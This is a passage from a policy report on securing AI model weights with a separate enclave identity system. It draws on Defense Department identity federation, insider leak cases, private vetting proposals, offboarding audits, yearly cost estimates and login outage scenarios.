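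The Department of Defense keeps separate roots for each classification level but is linking the identity systems within each level. Its *DoD Identity, Credential, and Access Management Federation Framework* (2024) describes a hub, run by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), through which the military services can accept each other's statements about users. If one service is breached, DISA can restrict what that service's identity provider does through the hub.

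The Army connected first, on the unclassified network. By August 2025, its own identity service supported about 1,600 applications there and more than 300 on the classified side, but DISA had not yet started a federation pilot on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network. At that level, the Department of Defense has since focused on federating with allies instead of running several large identity systems, MeriTalk reported in June 2026. The department's memo *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* calls for one centrally managed identity service for Secret networks.

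These efforts are compatible with separate roots because SIPRNet still does not accept assertions from an unclassified identity provider. An AI company could likewise have one well-run login for all its corporate systems and a separate one for its enclaves.

Consolidation still increases the damage from a break-in at the Secret level. The department exempts special access programs, which protect its most sensitive projects, from consolidation. Its 2023 instruction requires their systems to be managed independently. A company with several weight enclaves might want the same exemption for its newest model.

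DISA is looking to replace its current identity service, which it must extend to the Secret level by September 2027. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in its request, DISA attributes "severe latency" to the existing hub and seeks a commercial cloud product for both NIPRNet and SIPRNet. If DISA buys the same software for both networks, both could share its flaws.

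### Three insiders with valid credentials

Insiders, not outsiders with forged credentials, committed the best-known thefts from classified networks. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira each had authorized access to the network they took documents from.

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. An Air Force official quoted in Stives's *AFGSC leads DoD's new SIPRNet token program* later cited the leak as a reason for the new tokens, saying it had revealed "a blind spot in protecting our classified networks". But a token would have let Manning in, because she was a legitimate user. It would mainly have made her activity easier to trace.

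Two other changes addressed her method more directly. The Pentagon stopped most SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media. In 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires agencies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programs. These programs include monitoring what individual employees do on classified computers.

Snowden, a contractor and system administrator for the NSA, took a large number of Top Secret documents in 2013. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a colleague let him use a certificate to reach material he could not open himself, and Snowden captured the colleague's password. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, better credentials might have limited what he took, but he already had wide access of his own.

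The NSA responded by requiring two people for sensitive administration and announcing that it would cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent, mostly through automation. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified information in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. He typed it out at first and later shared photographs of printed pages. Supervisors had already caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon ordered units to appoint Top Secret control officers and to plan for phone detectors in secure rooms.

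A second identity system at an AI company would likewise not stop one of the 20 people with permission to copy weights from stealing them. The relevant defenses are the two-person rules and physical output limits described earlier, along with staff who act on warning signs.

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect than documents. A terabyte would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, so nobody could steal a frontier model on paper, as Teixeira did with intelligence reports. But a description of a new training method might fit on one page, and an engineer could remember it.

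### What an AI company cannot copy

The government investigates users before issuing them tokens. Its investigators can consult records that private employers cannot legally see, and a clearance holder who lies to them risks prosecution. A company can check criminal records and call references, but it may have no way to learn that a foreign intelligence service has approached a candidate.

Companies also lack accredited buildings. Government specialists inspect and approve rooms for classified work, and space is so scarce that the Pentagon has started a program of mobile secure facilities (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Unveils Secure Space Network*). Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its facilities. This would be much quicker, but the person approving a room would work for the company that wants to use it.

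The threat of prison is also weaker for people who steal model weights. For leaking classified information, Manning was sentenced to 35 years, which Obama later commuted, and Teixeira to 15. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors have to show that the material was a trade secret and whom the thief meant to benefit. The threat has limits for classified leaks too, since Snowden lives in Russia and has not appeared before a US court.

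Finally, government employees tolerate delays that AI engineers probably would not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the security clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018, when the backlog exceeded 700,000 investigations. An engineer who had to wait a year to work on a new model could take a job at a rival.

### Private vetting as a substitute

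Thiergart and colleagues propose the closest private-sector equivalent to security clearances. Their draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights.

| Level | What the company requires |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A background disclosure form, a confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
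| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person rules |
| 5 | Special rules for weight custodians, intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving the company |

Each level adds to the ones below it. Staff at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's security clearance form, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It can suspend a person's access if warning signs appear.

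Private vetting should catch some people with undisclosed debts, false résumés or obvious conflicts of interest. It is less likely to catch a recruit whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it is adequate for SL5. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

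Classified contracts would give some employees government security clearances, but these are generally open only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers who are not. Agencies could cover more people by sharing information about candidates with companies. But if an agency told a company that a candidate posed a risk without saying why, the candidate might lose a job over an accusation they could not answer.

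The company could require a government clearance before enrolling someone, then issue its own login card from its own root certificate authority. If an enclave accepted government tokens directly, whoever controlled the government's certificate authorities could create a credential for it.

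## What does it cost to run two identity systems, and do they stay separate?

Much of the cost of a second identity system is the same for 20 users as for 200, because the company needs servers, administrators and audits either way. The rest grows with each person who carries a second laptop and switches between two logins every day. Microsoft retired the red forest partly because it was expensive, so advocates of separation need to show that an enclave would be cheaper.

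### A yearly budget for 100 users

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees runs its own directory and login servers for an enclave with 100 users, the highest of RAND's caps on access at SL3. AI companies don't publish what such systems cost, so every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Fixed cost per year | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $1 million, spread over five years | $200,000 | |
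| Servers and licenses | Two login servers, signing hardware, a gateway and software | $150,000 | |
| Administrators | Four engineers who share on-call duty and each give three-quarters of their time, at $300,000 a year for a full-time post | $900,000 | |
| Monitoring | One full-time analyst at the same rate | $300,000 | |
| Audits | An outside assessment and a test break-in | $150,000 | |
| Second workstation | A $2,700 laptop, replaced every three years | | $900 |
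| Credentials | Two hardware keys or cards, with replacements | | $100 |
| User support | One more engineer for every 300 users | | $1,000 |
| Lost time | 10 minutes a day for 230 days, at $300 an hour | | $11,500 |
| Total | | $1.7 million | $13,500 |

For 100 users, the total is $3.05 million a year, which is $30,500 per user or $610 for each of the 5,000 employees. An enclave with 20 users would cost almost $2 million, nearly all of it fixed, and one with 500 users would cost $8.45 million, mostly in lost time. Fixed and per-user costs are equal at about 126 users.

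Lost time is the least certain figure. If the second login and laptop take half an hour of each user's day instead of 10 minutes, the total for 100 users rises to $5.35 million. Engineers who spend whole days inside the enclave might lose very little time, while researchers who keep switching in and out could easily lose more.

A dedicated cloud tenant would reduce the fixed cost. If it halved the administrators' work and saved $100,000 on servers, the total would fall to $2.5 million. Users would lose just as much time. Microsoft also warns that isolating tenants makes administration more complex at first.

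### Published costs

The best published comparison is the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a rule on how defense contractors must protect government information. It estimates that meeting the extra requirements of Level 3, the strictest level, would cost a small firm $2.7 million once and $490,000 a year after that. A larger firm would pay $21.1 million once and $4.12 million a year after that. With the one-time cost spread over five years, the total is about $1 million a year for the small firm and $8.3 million a year for the larger one.

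Excluding lost time, as the department's figures do, the 100-user enclave costs $1.9 million a year. That falls plausibly between the two, but Level 3 covers much more than identity, so the comparison is only a rough check. The department's pay rates are lower than those in the table. Its most expensive IT specialist costs $116.87 an hour including benefits, or about $243,000 a year. The department estimates that an outside assessment for the less demanding Level 2 costs a larger company about $118,000 every three years, which would leave most of the audit budget for the test break-in.

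The credentials themselves are cheap. GSA, which supplies smart cards to much of the US government, charges $23 to enrol someone, $30 for the card and $3.95 a month after the first 30 days (*View price list*). Credentials for 100 users, plus an enrolment station, would cost about $12,000 in the first year. But GSA's service has issued more than 1.2 million cards for 105 agencies (Collins, 2025), so it can spread the cost of its staff and servers over far more people than an enclave can.

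### How the systems drift back together

Drift is the gradual departure of a running system from its design. Russinovich, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, describes an example from the company in *Building security that lasts*. Users with no account in a tenant could still log in to it through a feature called passthrough authentication. Microsoft fixed the problem, but it kept coming back until the company made someone responsible for it and enforced the fix systematically.

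Drift might start during a weekend migration, when an administrator lets the enclave accept corporate logins so that a contractor can help, then forgets to reverse the change. Every such exception should have an owner and an expiry date that the software enforces. Microsoft's consumer-account team did something similar when it phased out an unsafe way of checking certificates. It blocked new applications from using the method, put existing ones on a temporary list, and removed each one after it had switched methods.

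Organizations delay updates for more defensible reasons. HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* summarizes audits of three Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies that had skipped some required security settings and updates for fear of disrupting operations. An engineer three weeks into a training run would have the same reason to postpone a restart.

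Reused passwords can also link the two systems, as they may have linked the Polish wind farms. A reused PIN matters less because it doesn't work without the hardware key.

The hardest kind of drift to prevent is researchers moving their work to the side where it is easier. Someone tired of switching laptops may export a small model, a set of results or some notes on a training method, then continue on the corporate side. The enclave's limit on outgoing data would stop a terabyte of weights but not files this small. Russinovich warns that teams will bypass security measures that are too burdensome. According to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, the company surveys its engineers' attitudes to security partly to learn whether they will keep using a control or bypass it. An AI company could survey its researchers for the same reason, and treat a slow export process as a security problem.

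### How often organizations miss a leaver

Most of the available figures on orphaned accounts, which stay open after their owners leave, come from audits of US agencies. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) describes an audit of Customs and Border Protection that ran from October 2024 to December 2025. The agency had failed to promptly disable 20 percent of the sampled employee accounts and 15 percent of the contractor accounts. Of the employees who had moved to new positions, 17 percent kept access they no longer needed. The agency blamed human error and its inability to track changes to accounts over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*.

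Other agencies did worse, though auditors used different definitions of "late". In a statistical sample from fiscal 2021 of 297 people who had left the US immigration service, 98 could still reach the network more than 24 hours after leaving, and 48 of them kept access for at least 22 days (HSToday describes the audit). At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 159 of 190 people who had left had access after their last day, and 25 still had it at least 45 days later, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023).

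DHS also had trouble revoking smart cards when people left. FedAgent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* covers 137,375 cardholders who left between fiscal 2018 and 2021. DHS revoked 51 percent of their cards within the required 18 hours and 22 percent late, and may never have revoked the other 27 percent. According to The Intercept (2022), auditors couldn't be sure because the software that was supposed to track revocations had problems.

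These audits mostly measured how well agencies manage their main systems. The accounts that Federal Trade Commission staff hold with outside legal research services are closer to a second directory. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 people who left in fiscal 2024. The agency closed 5 of their 13 accounts with one service and 1 of their 3 with another between 8 and 59 days late. The sample was small and not random.

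The same audit contains a rare measurement of a workaround. Staff marked office keys as returned before getting them back in 10 of 12 cases, and did the same with identity cards in 9 of 20. They did this because they also used the system to count current employees, and open tasks made the count wrong. They tracked the missing items elsewhere. The auditors found no resulting security incident, and the agency has stopped the practice. An enclave's managers should still check that a key is in the safe before trusting a record of its return.

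Suppose 15 of the 100 enclave users leave each year. At Customs and Border Protection's rate, three of them would keep an open enclave account for a while. If the enclave requires both logins and each directory independently fails to remove one in five of them on time, only 4 percent would keep both accounts, or about one person every 20 months. The second login gives no such protection when one late message from the personnel office delays both removals.

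Transfers are more dangerous in a system with two logins. Someone who moves from model training to sales keeps a valid corporate account, so only the enclave's own staff can end their access. A manager should confirm every quarter that each person still needs access, and accounts that nobody confirms should expire automatically. *How to Reduce Terminated User Exceptions in Your Next Audit*, by the accounting firm Weaver, similarly recommends setting expiry dates on the accounts of staff who have given notice, because IT departments often learn of a departure on the day it happens or later.

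Employees who leave also have to return their second laptops. MeriTalk reports that the IRS was missing 4 percent of more than 32,000 devices and other IT assets months after a wave of departures in 2025. At that rate, an enclave would lose less than one laptop a year.

### A feed that can only suspend accounts

The one-way personnel feed proposed earlier would prevent many of these lapses. The University of Pennsylvania suggests that people who manage application accounts get a regular report of terminated employees from the personnel office. An enclave could automate this as follows:

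1. Every hour, the corporate personnel system produces a list of the employee numbers of people who have left, changed jobs or gone on long leave.
2. The list enters the enclave over a link that carries nothing back.
3. A program inside rejects anything that is not a list of employee numbers, then looks up each number in the enclave's own records.
4. It suspends the matching accounts and ends their sessions.
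5. Two enclave administrators must approve any reactivation after checking with the person and their manager.

The program's account in the directory should only have permission to suspend users. Then even an attacker who found a flaw in the program could not use that account to create a user, lift a suspension or add someone to a group. When someone changes jobs, the feed suspends their old access, and enclave staff decide what access the new job requires.

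An attacker who controls the personnel system can still lock people out by reporting that all 100 users have resigned. The program can limit the damage by automatically suspending at most five people a day and referring the rest to the officer on duty. With 15 departures a year, it would rarely reach that limit except during layoffs, which the company can announce to the officer in advance. The feed should not be able to suspend the sealed emergency accounts or the few administrators who can reverse a suspension, so enclave staff would have to remove those administrators by hand when they leave.

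The attacker could also keep a dismissed employee off the list, which would leave their enclave account open until its quarterly expiry date. When someone is dismissed, their manager should therefore phone the enclave as well. If no list arrives for several hours, the program should alert someone but not suspend every account, or an attacker could lock everyone out by cutting a cable.

### When a login system fails

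In early September 2026, an authentication fault in Microsoft 365 disrupted email and several other services. *Microsoft Outlook Down Again?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the problem came from a core configuration and that thousands of users had reported trouble three days in a row. A company that used Microsoft's login for both its office and its enclave could have had trouble logging in to both at once.

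Applications that rely on another system for login are also affected by its faults. During a different Microsoft disruption that November, an online education company warned of occasional sign-in failures for people who logged in through Microsoft 365, according to Pingoru's *CYPHER Learning* (2026).

| What the enclave accepts | If the corporate login fails | If the enclave login fails |
|---|---|---|
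| Corporate login only | Nobody can log in on either side | Does not apply |
| Enclave login only | Enclave users can keep working | Corporate users can keep working |
| Both logins together | Nobody can start a new enclave session | Corporate users can keep working |

Training jobs that are already running should continue in every case, as long as the machines identify one another with certificates and don't need a person to log in. Two tenants from the same vendor may fail at the same time, so a company should not count on the second as a backup.

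Requiring both logins adds little to the yearly cost. If the corporate system is down for nine hours a year at random times, about two of those hours fall within the working day. If all 100 users are idle during that time, at $300 an hour each, the company loses about $57,000 a year.

Waiving the corporate login whenever it is down to avoid that loss would be a mistake, because an attacker who had taken over the corporate provider could switch it off and then have only one login left to defeat.

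### How many users make separation too expensive

Critics of a second system can argue that the company should instead spend the money on its corporate login, which also protects everything else. Suppose spending an extra $2 million a year on hardening the corporate system would halve its yearly chance of a takeover, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Under the earlier assumptions, adding a second login without hardening the corporate one reduces the yearly risk to the weights to 0.6 percent, even with a shared cause of failure. Adding the second login and hardening the corporate one reduces it to 0.55 percent.

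The value of each reduction depends on the cost of a theft. The table gives the number of enclave users below which the second system is worth its price.

| Loss from a theft of the weights | Second system instead of hardening | Second system on top of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4 | About 130 users | Not worth it at any size |
| $200 million, roughly the reported cost of Gemini Ultra | About 300 users | About 160 users |
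| $1 billion | About 1,400 users | About 1,300 users |

Training costs are only a rough guide to the loss from a theft, since the company still has its model. The harm from a rival's gains or a criminal's use of the model could be much greater, and much of it may fall on people outside the company. The figures for a $1 billion loss also overstate the case for separation, because a directory with 1,300 users would lose most of the advantages of a small one.

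Both readings of the cost can therefore be right, depending on how many people use the second system. For the 50 people RAND would let work directly with the weights at SL3, it costs about $2.4 million a year, which is small compared with a $200 million loss from theft. For 1,000 researchers it costs $15.2 million a year, and the company would do better to harden the corporate login unless a theft would cause a far larger loss. If the loss would be $200 million and the company plans to harden its corporate login anyway, the case for a second system becomes doubtful at about 160 users.

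If the system takes half an hour of each user's day, the limit falls from 160 to about 60 users. A company that chooses separation instead of hardening also bears any other losses that hardening would have prevented. If those losses come to $1 million a year, each limit in the middle column falls by about 74 users.

A company above the limit can also reduce how many people need an enclave account. If 200 of its 300 researchers only ask a model questions, they can use a narrow interface with their corporate login. Enclave accounts for the other 100 would cost $3.05 million a year, instead of $5.75 million for all 300.
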